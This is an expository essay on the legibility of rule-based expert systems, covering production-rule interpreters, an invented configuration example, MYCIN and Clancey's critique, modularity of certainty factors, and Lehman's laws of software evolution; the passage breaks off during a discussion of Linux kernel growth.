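# Whether people can still understand large hand-written rule bases

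## How a rule base runs and what it means to understand one

A rule-based system is a computer program that reasons from many separate hand-written statements. Most have the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". Some systems instead use logical assertions, such as "every penguin is a bird", and derive further facts from them. People have built such programs to configure computers, suggest the cause of an infection and decide who qualifies for a public benefit. A person can read any one statement, so many builders expected people to keep understanding the whole program as it grew. Whether that follows depends on how the statements affect one another when the program runs.

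### Rules, facts and the cycle

A production rule is an if-then statement whose action may run when its conditions match the current facts. The rules together make up the rule base. A separate store, the working memory, holds the facts. It starts with the details of one case, such as a customer's order, and changes as rules run. An interpreter applies the rules to the facts.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how an interpreter runs the rules of a program, better known as XCON, that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The interpreter first finds every match, meaning every combination of a rule with facts that satisfy its conditions. It then selects one match and carries out the rule's action, which typically adds, changes or deletes facts. Because these changes may allow different rules to match, the interpreter repeats both steps until no rule matches or an action halts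 the run.

Several rules often match at once, and conflict resolution picks which one fires, or acts. It may favour the rule that matches the newest facts (recency) or the one with the more detailed conditions (specificity). Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate specificity with one rule that birds can fly and another that birds which are penguins cannot. Both match a penguin, and the more specific rule should fire. Most interpreters also apply refraction, which lets a rule fire only once on the same facts, and many let programmers assign rules priority numbers.

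The *LEX Strategy*, one of seven settings in the rule language CLIPS, ranks matches by recency and specificity. Each fact carries a number, and newer facts have higher numbers. The interpreter compares the newest fact behind each match, then the next newest, and so on. If one match runs out of facts while the two are still tied, the match with more facts goes first. The interpreter counts the comparisons in each rule's conditions only if the two tie completely.

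The conflict resolution strategy affects the result, although it appears in no rule. According to the CLIPS user's guide, someone who runs another developer's system under different settings may find it "inefficient or even incorrect". Commercial engines also differ in how they order rules of equal priority. On W3C's page *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, where vendors described their engines, Oracle's entry leaves this order unspecified, while ILOG's engine applies hidden tie-breakers so that the same starting facts always lead to the same conclusions.

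Reasoning from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would justify it. MYCIN, a medical program that McDermott contrasts with his own, took a possible cause of a blood infection and searched for rules that could establish it. If one of a rule's conditions was unknown, the program searched for other rules that could help determine it, and so on back to the patient's data. The path still depends on which other rules supply the missing conclusions.

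### Configuring one cabinet

An invented case, much simpler than the power-supply rules that McDermott prints but modelled on them, shows the cycle at work. A memory module sits in a cabinet with two empty slots. The module needs a power supply, and the supply needs a slot. There are four rules:

- *Add-supply*: if a module has no power supply and there is no spare supply on the order, then add a supply to the order.
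- *Place-supply*: if a module has no power supply, there is a spare supply on the order and a slot is empty, then put the supply in that slot and connect it to the module.
- *Add-cabinet*: if a module has no power supply, there is a spare supply on the order and no slot is empty, then add a cabinet with one empty slot.
- *Cover-slot*: if a slot is empty, then fit a plain cover to it.

Working memory starts with three facts, numbered in the order they arrived. Fact 1 is that slot 1 of cabinet 1 is empty, fact 2 is that slot 2 is empty, and fact 3 is that cabinet 1 holds a memory module with no power supply. The interpreter follows the LEX strategy. In the table, each rule is followed by the numbers of the facts it matches, newest first. A condition that requires something to be absent adds no number.

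| Cycle | Matches | Rule that fires | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add-supply (3); Cover-slot (2); Cover-slot (1) | Add-supply | Fact 4: there is a spare supply on the order |
| 2 | Place-supply (4, 3, 2); Place-supply (4, 3, 1); Cover-slot (2); Cover-slot (1) | Place-supply, with slot 2 | Slot 2 holds the supply and the module has power |
| 3 | Cover-slot (1) | Cover-slot | Slot 1 has a plain cover |
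| 4 | None | None | The run ends |

The customer gets one cabinet, with everything in its place. Now suppose that hardware engineers find that memory modules run hot, and ask for vented covers on the empty slots of any cabinet that holds one. The obvious course is to copy Cover-slot and add a condition, which is how McDermott often corrected a rule that was too general:

- *Vent-slot*: if a cabinet holds a memory module and a slot in that cabinet is empty, then fit a vented cover to the slot.

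Read alone, the rule is correct. It expresses the engineers' request exactly, and nobody edits the four existing rules. The same order now runs like this:

| Cycle | Matches | Rule that fires | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vent-slot (3, 2); Vent-slot (3, 1); Add-supply (3); Cover-slot (2); Cover-slot (1) | Vent-slot, with slot 2 | Slot 2 has a vented cover |
| 2 | Vent-slot (3, 1); Add-supply (3); Cover-slot (1) | Vent-slot, with slot 1 | Slot 1 has a vented cover |
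| 3 | Add-supply (3) | Add-supply | Fact 4: there is a spare supply on the order |
| 4 | Add-cabinet (4, 3) | Add-cabinet | Fact 5: a slot in cabinet 2 is empty |
| 5 | Place-supply (5, 4, 3); Cover-slot (5) | Place-supply | The supply is in cabinet 2 and the module has power |
| 6 | None | None | The run ends |

The customer now pays for a second cabinet because covers have closed both slots in the first. The problem starts in cycle 1, when Add-supply and Vent-slot both match fact 3, the newest fact. The system runs Vent-slot because it also matches a slot, and so matches more facts than Add-supply.

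### Rule interaction and emergent control flow

A rule interaction occurs when one rule changes whether another rule fires, when it fires, or what result it produces. Vent-slot did all three. It caused Add-cabinet to fire where it had not fired before, delayed Place-supply from cycle 2 to cycle 5, and changed which cabinet Place-supply put the supply in.

The interaction did damage because the original rules relied on an order of steps (get a supply, place it, then cover what is left) that no rule states. In this emergent control flow, the order results from which rules happen to match. In a conventional language, according to the CLIPS manual, the programmer explicitly defines the starting point, the stopping point and the sequence of operations.

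W3C's *RIF Production Rule Dialect* (2012), a standard format for exchanging rules between engines, also shows how order can change the result. In one example, a shop has two rules. One promotes a Silver customer to Gold if the shopping cart is worth at least 2,000, and the other takes 5% off the cart of any Silver or Gold customer. John is Silver, with a cart worth 2,000. The promotion rule has the higher priority, so John becomes Gold and the cart then drops to 1,900. If the priorities were reversed, the discount would come first, the cart would fall below the threshold, and John would stay Silver.

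Vent-slot lacked the condition that nothing else needs the slot. That condition concerns power supplies, and an engineer thinking about covers has no particular reason to think of it. Cover-slot lacks the same condition and had caused no trouble, so the omission doesn't clearly make Vent-slot a bad rule. In *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints* (1981), McDermott and Steele argued that each rule in the configuration program defined exactly the situations in which it could apply, so there were "no necessary interdependencies" among the rules. But when they added 87 rules for customers' special requirements, they had to put extra conditions on about 20 old rules so that the new ones could take effect. Most of the old rules needed no change, which supports their position, but someone still had to find the 20 or so that did.

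A programmer can avoid the problem by making sure that only one rule ever matches at a time, but the CLIPS user's guide concludes that a program for which this works "can be well represented by a sequential program" and so didn't need to be written as rules. A common compromise is to group rules into phases. Each rule gets an extra condition naming its phase, and some rules move the run from one phase to the next. If Cover-slot and Vent-slot belonged to a finishing phase, the supply would be in its slot before either could fire. Brachman and Levesque note that phases let rules imitate ordinary control structures, though complex control remains difficult. The next author also has to learn the phases, since Vent-slot is safe only if its author puts it in the right one.

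### Four tests of understanding

People who say that they understand a rule base may mean quite different things by it. Four tests separate them:

1. Can the person read a rule, and state when it applies and what it does?
2. Can the person follow a trace, which is a record of the rules that acted in one run and the facts they used?
3. Can the person predict how the system will behave on a new case?
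4. Can the person predict the effect of a change to the rules?

The legibility of a system is the degree to which people can pass these tests for it.

Someone can read rules and follow traces and still be unable to predict what a rule base will do. Suppose a person has read the four original rules and checked every line of the first table, and is then given an order for the same hardware with the module listed first. The module becomes fact 1 and the slots become facts 2 and 3. Because the slots are now the newest facts, Cover-slot fires twice before Add-supply fires, and the run ends with a second cabinet. The first run went well only because somebody entered the slots before the module. This isn't written in any rule, and it is hard to see in the trace because Add-cabinet never fires there. Predicting the effect of a change is no easier. A person could read Vent-slot, agree with every word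 and approve it without foreseeing what it would do.

W3C writes the evaluation of a rule base as Eval(RS, LS, H, w), where RS is the set of rules, LS is the conflict resolution strategy, H is the test for when to halt, and w is the starting facts. A person who reads a rule sees one member of RS, and a person who follows a trace sees one run, with all four inputs fixed. To predict a new case, however, they have to work out what happens when w changes. To predict the effect of changing the rules, they have to vary RS as well, usually for many values of w.

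With five rules, a patient reader can pass all four tests by working through the rules as in the tables. That method takes much more work as the rule base grows. Five rules form 10 pairs that might interact, whereas the 772 rules that McDermott's program had in 1980 form 297,606. McDermott tried to work out how many different rules could fire immediately before or after each rule, and judged an exact answer "more or less impossible", because it would mean tracing the effects of every possible order. Even a person who studied the traces of 20 sample runs would not have seen every rule act, because about a third of the rules that did more than produce output never fired in those runs.

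These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect. McDermott had divided the task into subtasks with about eight rules each, and a rule could fire only during its own subtask. Eight rules form only 28 pairs. McDermott found that changes rarely had harmful side effects and that these usually stayed within one subtask, although the program was less than a year and a half old when he reported this.

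### Who needs to understand

The author of a rule base is often a knowledge engineer, someone who turns experts' knowledge into rules and maintains them. Authors have an advantage over later maintainers because they remember things they never wrote down, such as the assumption that covers go on last. A later maintainer lacks those memories but still has to predict the effect of editing the rules whenever a product or regulation changes.

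An auditor wants to know whether the system behaves acceptably over a range of cases, and may learn part of this by checking its outputs without reading any rules. In 1979 six experts examined the configurations that McDermott's program produced for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and their checks exposed 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. Such checks give good evidence about those 50 orders, but weaker evidence about orders unlike them.

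People affected by a decision may struggle even to read the rules. McDermott printed his rules in English, but in the programming language a rule "looks only remotely like its English equivalent", and people who did not know the language needed "a human translator". In any case, they usually want an explanation of their own result. A customer who asked why the bill included a second cabinet could truthfully be told that no slot was empty, which is the condition that Add-cabinet tests. To find out that the program had covered the empty slots itself, the customer would need the full trace, and would also have to know that the program should have covered them later.

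## Rules as readable knowledge, and what MYCIN's rules left out (1972–1989)

Doctors who consulted MYCIN could ask it to explain its result for their case. Researchers at Stanford University began work on the program in about 1972, to advise on bacterial infections and drugs to treat them, and by October 1975 it had some 200 rules. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, write that the program had to give coherent reasons for its advice and not be a "black box". This was perhaps their main motive for choosing symbolic reasoning over a purely statistical method. They also expected medical knowledge to keep changing, so they needed to store it in a form that people could extend.

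As MYCIN's developers recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, before turning to rules they tried a network of labelled links between concepts, and struggled to get even a page or two of a medical textbook into it. Asking specialists for everything they knew was useless. But specialists could discuss a difficult patient and defend one decision at a time, and each defence gave the developers a small piece of knowledge to write down as a rule. The specialists could then easily read and criticise the rule. The developers intended each rule to include all the context it needed, in terms that doctors already used, so that it made sense alone.

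### The argument from modularity

Davis and King make the fullest early case for rules in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey from the mid-1970s. They compare rules with the procedures of a conventional program, where one procedure runs because another calls it by name, at a point the programmer chose. Anyone who adds a procedure must therefore edit other code to call it. Removing a procedure leaves behind a call to something that no longer exists, and even if the computer skipped that call, later steps would run in circumstances the programmer never intended.

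Production rules never call each other. The interpreter chooses the next rule from the contents of working memory, so a new rule can take effect as soon as its conditions match, without any edit to the old ones. Deleting a rule is just as easy, and each step stays plausible because the remaining rules still fire only when their own conditions hold. Davis and King suggest demonstrating this by removing rules one after another, and they expect many systems to keep behaving reasonably for some time. Because the rules in expert systems often overlap, they say, these systems should survive this better than psychological models.

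MYCIN was a favourable case for the argument. It reasoned backwards from a goal and normally tried every rule that bore on that goal, so conflict resolution mattered much less than in a forward-chaining system. Specialists could supply rules in any order, and a program could often add a new rule automatically.

Davis and King thought that a production system is hard to analyse mainly because its rules do not call each other directly, which is also what makes the rules separable. Someone who reads a rule base learns what knowledge the system may contain, but much less about how it works. Davis and King claimed, in effect, that people could read a rule and safely add or delete one, but they doubted that reading the rules would be enough to predict what the system would do in a run.

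### Answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN had two commands for following a single run. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and prints rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule adds strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

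A second WHY moves up one level, and MYCIN replies that rule 3 uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW to learn where the condition about oxygen came from, and MYCIN cites rule 27, which gave 0.8 for that condition and 0.2 for growth only without oxygen. When the doctor types HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied it at question 11.

The program could do this because it kept its trace as a tree. Each point in the tree was a goal, listed with the rules MYCIN had tried for it and whether each had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The developers also built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for its English wording, so the program could translate a new rule without a hand-written explanation. The doctor therefore saw a translation of the rule the program had used, rather than a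 separate account that might be out of date. This worked well for reading a rule and following a trace.

### One rule taken apart

William Clancey, a member of the project, then tried to teach medical students with the same rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. If the rules were readable expert knowledge, students should be able to learn from them. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a report that became a journal article in 1983, attributes this to the rules themselves. He also reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify, and he gives the same cause.

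One of his examples is rule 535, which has five conditions:

1. The infection to be treated is meningitis.
2. The only evidence available is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, the rule concludes that the cause might be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). A doctor can read this at once. The conditions look alike but serve different purposes, and only the fifth is the evidence that the rule is about.

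The first three conditions control the order of the work. MYCIN checks conditions in sequence, and if the answer to one has not yet been established, it works that out before moving on. It therefore determines what kind of infection the patient has before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. The order of the conditions encodes a diagnostic plan, which is to start with broad classes of disease and narrow them down, even though order makes no logical difference to conditions joined by "and". About 40 rules have similar opening conditions. The top-level rule, number 92, is more openly a procedure. Its conditions direct the program to gather information about cultures, decide which organisms need treatment, and then consider what else might be present. To see the whole plan, Clancey had to draw the rules as a tree with rule 92 at the top and list the order in which MYCIN would finish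 each goal.

Condition 4 rests on the social assumption that children are not alcoholics, so it isn't medical evidence either. It saves the program from asking about a child's drinking. Other assumptions of this kind were written as separate rules, for example that a patient who has had no surgery has had no cardiac surgery. A maintainer reviewing such assumptions would have had to look for them both within the conditions of other rules and as rules of their own.

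The rule omits the medical reason that links condition 5 to the conclusion. An alcoholic patient may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs, and the patient's defences against infection are also weaker. The reader also has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. *E. coli* reaches the patient by a different causal path, so the rule needs a second justification, which it also omits.

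The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and officially express how far the evidence lowers or raises belief in a conclusion. But Clancey notes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the article, that the factors in rules like this one also reflect how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader can't tell how much of the figure 0.3 reflects the organism's likelihood and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

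MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is simply the order in which people entered them, so it considers alcoholism under rule 535 before steroids under rule 543. A doctor who follows the trace therefore sees some steps whose order reflects medical strategy and others whose order is accidental, and the trace doesn't distinguish them. Typing WHY doesn't help, because it prints a rule's conditions without showing what each one is for.

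### Why newcomers found the rules hard to change

A much shorter rule in MYCIN excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. It leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A reader who knows this can see that the rule should be broken when the infection may kill the child and the drug would not. Without the reason, a reader can't tell whether an exception would be sensible or dangerous, even if the rule itself is easy to read.

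Another rule relates the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid to four types of meningitis, with certainty factors for each of five bands. An expert summed up the main idea by saying that a low level suggests a viral infection and a level above 100 suggests one of the other three types. The rule doesn't include this summary, and Clancey argues that a physician new to MYCIN would need to know why the rule's table was correct before changing it.

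The meanings of terms also drifted. The rule authors had used "significance" for a culture that gave evidence of infection, and later for one that was free of contamination. MYCIN could still reach correct conclusions because the rules that set the term were consistent with the rules that used it, but a new author had to discover what the term had come to mean. Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to unravel their rules when he rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which states diagnostic strategy separately from medical facts.

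Carelessness was not the only reason this knowledge was left out. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The rule authors believed that MYCIN performed well without the extra knowledge, and several formal evaluations of its advice supported this belief. The rule authors also added places to record a rule's author, references to the medical literature and, for some complicated rules, a written justification. These notes could help a maintainer, but the program didn't use them in its reasoning.

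Clancey's evidence is a close reading of one program by someone inside the project. He did not time newcomers or count their mistakes, so the study can't show how much harder the rules were to modify than some alternative. It does show which knowledge the rules left out, and that even a colleague of the rule writers, with the full rule base in front of him, had to ask them for it.

### Two kinds of modularity

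Certainty factors caused a further problem that documentation could not have removed. MYCIN's developers had assumed that a specialist could always write a new rule without looking at the others. They withdraw part of this claim in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how they built the rule base. Some specialists did better when they could see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. The developers also write that they had "incorrectly" assumed specialists could avoid learning how the program combined the factors.

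*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a 1986 workshop paper cited by the date of its online edition, explains why an isolated number was so hard to choose. It argues that earlier writers, including Davis, had treated two kinds of modularity as one. Rules have syntactic modularity if people can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and the program still runs. They have semantic modularity if such a change leaves the other rules as true as they were before. The fact that rules never call each other guarantees only syntactic modularity.

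To make the second idea exact, Heckerman and Horvitz write the certainty factor of a rule as CF(H, E, e). H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence in the rule's conditions, and e is whatever other evidence is already known when the rule fires. A rule is semantically modular if the other evidence makes no difference:

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

The symbol ∅ means that nothing else is known. MYCIN stored one number for each pair of evidence and hypothesis, with no place for e, so every rule implicitly relied on this equation.

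The equation is a strong assumption about the world. MYCIN's designers required, among other things, that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. Heckerman and Horvitz state that any measure which meets these requirements must rise and fall with the likelihood ratio, λ. This ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

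λ(H, E, e) = p(E | H ∧ e) / p(E | ¬H ∧ e)

One conversion from λ to a certainty factor that agrees with MYCIN's way of combining factors is CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when it is at most 1. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has λ = 1 and a certainty factor of 0. Evidence that can occur only if the hypothesis is true has an infinite λ and a certainty factor of 1.

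When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, the modularity equation holds if and only if two others do:

p(E | H ∧ e) = p(E | H)

p(E | ¬H ∧ e) = p(E | ¬H)

Semantic modularity requires each piece of evidence E to be conditionally independent of the other evidence, given the hypothesis. Once we know whether the hypothesis is true or false, learning the other evidence must not change the probability of E.

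An example with three urns shows how easily the requirement fails. Urn 1 holds equal numbers of white and black balls, urn 2 holds only white balls, and urn 3 holds only black ones. Someone receives one of the urns, each with equal probability, and draws balls without looking inside, replacing each ball before the next draw. What certainty factor should the rule "if the ball is black, then this is urn 1" have?

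| What is known before the black ball | Chance of black from urn 1 | Chance of black if it is not urn 1 | λ | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| An earlier draw was white | 1/2 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |

With no earlier draw, "not urn 1" means urn 2 or urn 3 with equal probability, so the chance of a black ball is again a half. Drawing one therefore doesn't change the probability of urn 1. But if an earlier ball was white, urn 3 is impossible, and urn 2 has no black balls, so a black ball must have come from urn 1. No number between 0 and 1 is right for the rule in both situations, and understanding the sentence perfectly wouldn't help anyone pick one.

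The problem arises because there are more than two possibilities, so "not urn 1" is a mixture whose proportions change as evidence arrives. Such cases are common in medicine. An organism in a culture has one of many possible identities, and evidence against one candidate changes the mix of organisms that "not *E. coli*" covers.

Heckerman and Horvitz find a second common pattern that breaks modularity, in which one piece of evidence supports several hypotheses that other rules also address. In a story they borrow, a Mr Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off, then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The earthquake could have set off the alarm, so the alarm is now weaker evidence of a burglary. Rule 535 fits this pattern because it treats one fact, alcoholism, as evidence for two organisms, and other MYCIN rules also bear on each organism.

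They recommend influence diagrams instead. Arrows in these diagrams show which propositions affect which, and each proposition has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the propositions that point to it. Anyone adding a proposition must first reconsider the arrows, but then needs to revise only the tables of propositions whose incoming arrows have changed. For example, if Mr Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day, only the table for his neighbour's phone call has to change. However, the tables grow quickly. If ten yes-or-no propositions point to another proposition, its table covers 1,024 combinations.

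### Rules without certainty factors

Heckerman and Horvitz limit their argument to uncertain rules. Their example of a categorical rule, which holds without exception, is that if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect. If this is true, no other rule can make it false. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that categorical rules are semantically modular, except in the special case where someone adds a rule that contradicts an existing one. This is a large concession because most rule bases in business and government contain categorical rules.

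The concession concerns the truth of a statement, but a production rule also changes working memory. If rules only add facts and no rule tests whether a fact is absent, a system that runs until there is nothing left to add reaches the same conclusions whatever order the rules fire in, so the concession also holds for the running program. Production systems regularly break both conditions.

Rules that delete or replace facts can remove something another rule needs. The Vent-slot rule, which covered the empty slots in a cabinet, had no certainty factor and correctly expressed what the engineers wanted, but it used up the slot that the power supply needed. Davis and King describe a real case, a small production system that adds two digits. One of its rules takes the first digit off an ordered list to learn which number comes next. That rule can match when little more than the list is present,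 so it comes last. Davis and King point out that if it had come first, with the wording of every rule unchanged, "the system wouldn't add at all", because the rule would have used up the list before the other rules had read the numbers to be added.

Testing whether a value is missing also makes rules depend on one another. MYCIN had default rules of the form "if no value for X is known, conclude that X is Z". Such a rule gives the right result only if it runs after every other rule about X has failed, and the developers had to change the interpreter to ensure this order. Anyone who then added a rule that could establish X also stopped the default from firing in some cases, perhaps without knowing the default existed.

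### An experiment with sixty developers

An experiment from the late 1980s tested whether people could manage interactions between uncertain rules in a very small system. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013, the date of the online edition) recruited 60 volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas for *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*. Some were experienced knowledge engineers, and others had only just been introduced to the technology.

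The volunteers first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine had a 90% chance of malfunctioning when both readings were high, 20% when only one was high, and 10% when both were normal. The volunteers didn't know these figures, so they learned by guessing and then seeing the right answer. They continued until they were correct about 85% of the time over 20 trials, which is close to the best possible. Everyone therefore started with much the same expertise.

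The researchers randomly assigned ten volunteers to each of six methods of handling uncertainty, and each volunteer then used the assigned method to build an expert system for the machine. The researchers class two of the methods as rule-based: EMYCIN, which is MYCIN without the medical knowledge, and the method of PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals. The fuzzy-set method also used rules with numerical strengths, but volunteers using it first had to define which readings counted as high. All the volunteers could test their systems on any readings they liked and edit the rules or other contents until they were satisfied. Each finished system then diagnosed 30 test cases.

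| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when one reading was high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Simplified probability | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 93% | 60% |

All six methods did about equally well when the readings agreed, but when they conflicted, the two rule-based methods did far worse than a coin toss, even though always answering "working" would have been right about 80% of the time. During training, the volunteers in the two rule-based groups had been no more likely than the others to guess a malfunction from mixed readings, but they gave their rules for mixed readings strengths that were too high. For normal temperature with high pressure, the average strength, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 in both groups and between 0.33 and 0.50 in the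 other four.

Vaughan and colleagues conclude that these developers found it difficult to "identify and understand the interaction of parameters" in their rules. This difficulty can arise from the way MYCIN combines two positive certainty factors, x and y, into x + y − xy. Suppose a developer writes one rule for high temperature and one for high pressure, and wants a combined factor of about 0.8 when both are high. Giving each rule 0.55 achieves this, but then a single high reading counts 0.55 towards a malfunction, when the machine is probably fine. Lowering the factors improves the result for mixed readings, where only one is high, but makes the combined factor too low when both are high. A single rule that requires both readings would avoid the conflict, but the developer has to see that the two simpler rules are the problem. With the simplified probability method, which did best on mixed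 readings, developers had to state directly how often the machine fails when only one reading is high.

The experiment has clear limits. The researchers had no direct data on what the developers were thinking, so they inferred the explanation about interacting parameters from the pattern of errors. At least one person built a very accurate system with each method, so the rule-based methods could represent the problem. A few rounds of practice with two readings are also not much like years of medical experience. Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to express only simple relations when there are many sources of evidence, and that the two rule-based methods might then no longer be at a disadvantage.

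Still, two readings should have been the easy case. EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems with explicit rules for mixed readings were generally less accurate than systems that left them to the default values, so the errors did not come from forgetting about mixed readings. The volunteers' own ratings did not reveal the problem either. The six groups did not differ significantly in how comprehensive, consistent and easy to use they found their method, though none of them had another method to compare it with.

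## The laws of software evolution and the growth of complexity (1971 to now)

The McDonnell Douglas volunteers never had to maintain the small systems they built. A rule base in practical use may be changed for years, often by people who did not write it. The longest-running research on how such changes affect a program is about ordinary code. It began at IBM in the late 1960s, when Meir Lehman, later joined by Laszlo Belady, studied how the company developed OS/360, the operating system for its large computers.

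### Twenty-one releases of OS/360

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, used records from 21 releases of OS/360. The records gave the size of the system in modules (pieces of program that each had their own function), the number of modules that programmers added, deleted or changed, the release date, and the labour, machine time and money spent. The figures jumped about from one release to the next, but their averages followed smooth trends. Size grew by about 200 modules per release:

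size after release R ≈ 760 + 200R

The share of all modules that programmers had to handle for a release grew faster:

share handled ≈ 0.14 + 0.0012R²

This gives 26% at release 10 and 62% at release 20. The two formulas imply that programmers handled about 720 modules for release 10 and about 2,950 for release 20, and that each of these releases added roughly 200 new modules. The curve is uncertain, because an exponential one also fitted. Neither can continue for long, since the share can't exceed 100%. Belady and Lehman used this share as their measure of complexity. They called the definition "clearly inadequate", but they had data for it.

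Programmers handled about 11 modules a day for most of the system's life, despite large changes in methods, tools and staffing. Trying to go faster caused trouble in three releases that added well over 400 modules. One was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and after the last of them the system split into at least two systems.

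Belady and Lehman also noticed that when work went faster, programmers handled a larger share of the system. They inferred that hurried teams were removing the symptoms of faults and leaving the causes, and people who had worked on the project agreed. A repair can introduce a new fault, and repairing that fault can introduce another. Even if the total number of faults stays constant, their histories become more varied, and a maintainer needs to know those histories as well as the current code. Clancey had a similar problem with MYCIN's rules and had to ask the original authors what they had meant.

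### Three laws and two kinds of program

Lehman turned these observations into "laws of software evolution", three in 1974 and eight by 1996. Three of the eight bear most directly on whether people can keep understanding a program. In the wording of Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, they amount to this:

- *Continuing change*: people must keep adapting a system, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
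- *Increasing complexity*: as a system evolves, its complexity increases unless someone works to maintain or reduce it.
- *Conservation of familiarity*: developers, sales staff and users must all keep their "mastery of its content and behaviour". Growing too fast weakens that mastery, which limits how much a system can grow per release.

The third of these laws is close to a law about whether people can understand a system. Mastering the system's content resembles the first test of understanding, reading a rule, and mastering its behaviour resembles the third test, predicting a new case.

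Under the law of increasing complexity, a program grows more complex as it is changed unless people work to prevent it. Belady and Lehman had modelled a fixed budget that managers divide between progress, such as new features and repairs, and upkeep, such as documentation and learning how the system works. Neglected upkeep makes later work more expensive. In their simulations, managers neglected upkeep until progress slowed, spent more on it until things improved, and then cut back again. Complexity rose in the long run. Managers could prevent this by paying for enough upkeep, but Belady and Lehman thought it hard to motivate people to do work with no immediate benefit.

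Lehman at first applied the laws to "large" programs, but two programs of similar size could behave quite differently. In 1980 he instead classified programs by what they are for. An S-type program, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, has a fixed specification. People can in principle prove that the program meets its specification, and once it does, it is finished. An E-type program models some human activity or part of the world. Its specification goes out of date as the world changes and as people who use the program think of new things they want it to do. (A third class, P-type, covers problems that people can state exactly but solve only approximately.) The laws apply only to E-type programs.

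### Turski's growth formula

Władysław Turski of Warsaw University, who worked with Lehman in the 1990s, put the effect of complexity into a formula:

S(i+1) = S(i) + E/S(i)²

Here S(i) is the number of modules at release i, and E is a constant that stands for the effort put into each release. The run below starts with 1,000 modules and sets E at 200 million. These are round numbers chosen to resemble Fastwire, a financial transaction system made by the British company Logica. The first step adds 200,000,000/1,000², or 200 modules. The next adds 200,000,000/1,200², or about 139.

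| Release | Modules added in the model | Size in the model | Actual size of Fastwire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,000 | 977 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,344 |
| 3 | 139 | 1,339 | 1,390 |
| 6 | 84 | 1,629 | 1,595 |
| 11 | 56 | 1,952 | 1,902 |
| 19 | 39 | 2,311 | 2,315 |
| 21 | 36 | 2,385 | 2,699 |

The match is good until release 20, when a new major version added 381 modules at once. Lehman and colleagues report that a straight line fits the 21 releases about as well. They prefer Turski's formula partly because it needs fewer releases to settle. With E estimated from only the first six, it gave the size of all 21 with an average error of about 75 modules. Their argument that no system can grow forever is a weak reason to choose the formula over a straight line, because size under the formula also keeps rising, roughly with the cube root of the number of releases.

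The formula rests on a strong assumption about understanding, though it doesn't measure it directly. If a system doubles in size, the same effort adds only a quarter as many modules. The effort needed to add a module therefore rises with the square of the system's size, as does the number of pairs of existing modules. That would make sense if developers had to take account of how all the existing modules affect one another before adding anything, but much less sense if a new module interacts with only a few others. The formula also treats effort as constant, so it doesn't allow for a project recruiting more people to make up for greater complexity.

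### Linux, which grew faster

Linux, a free operating system, breaks both assumptions. In 2000, Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions of its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. They expected growth to slow down, since volunteers did much of the work with little central planning. Instead it had accelerated. For the development versions, the number of lines of code (leaving out comments and blanks) followed this curve almost exactly, with X as the number of days since version 1.0:

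lines ≈ 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

The kernel was therefore growing by about 250 lines a day at the start and by nearly 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

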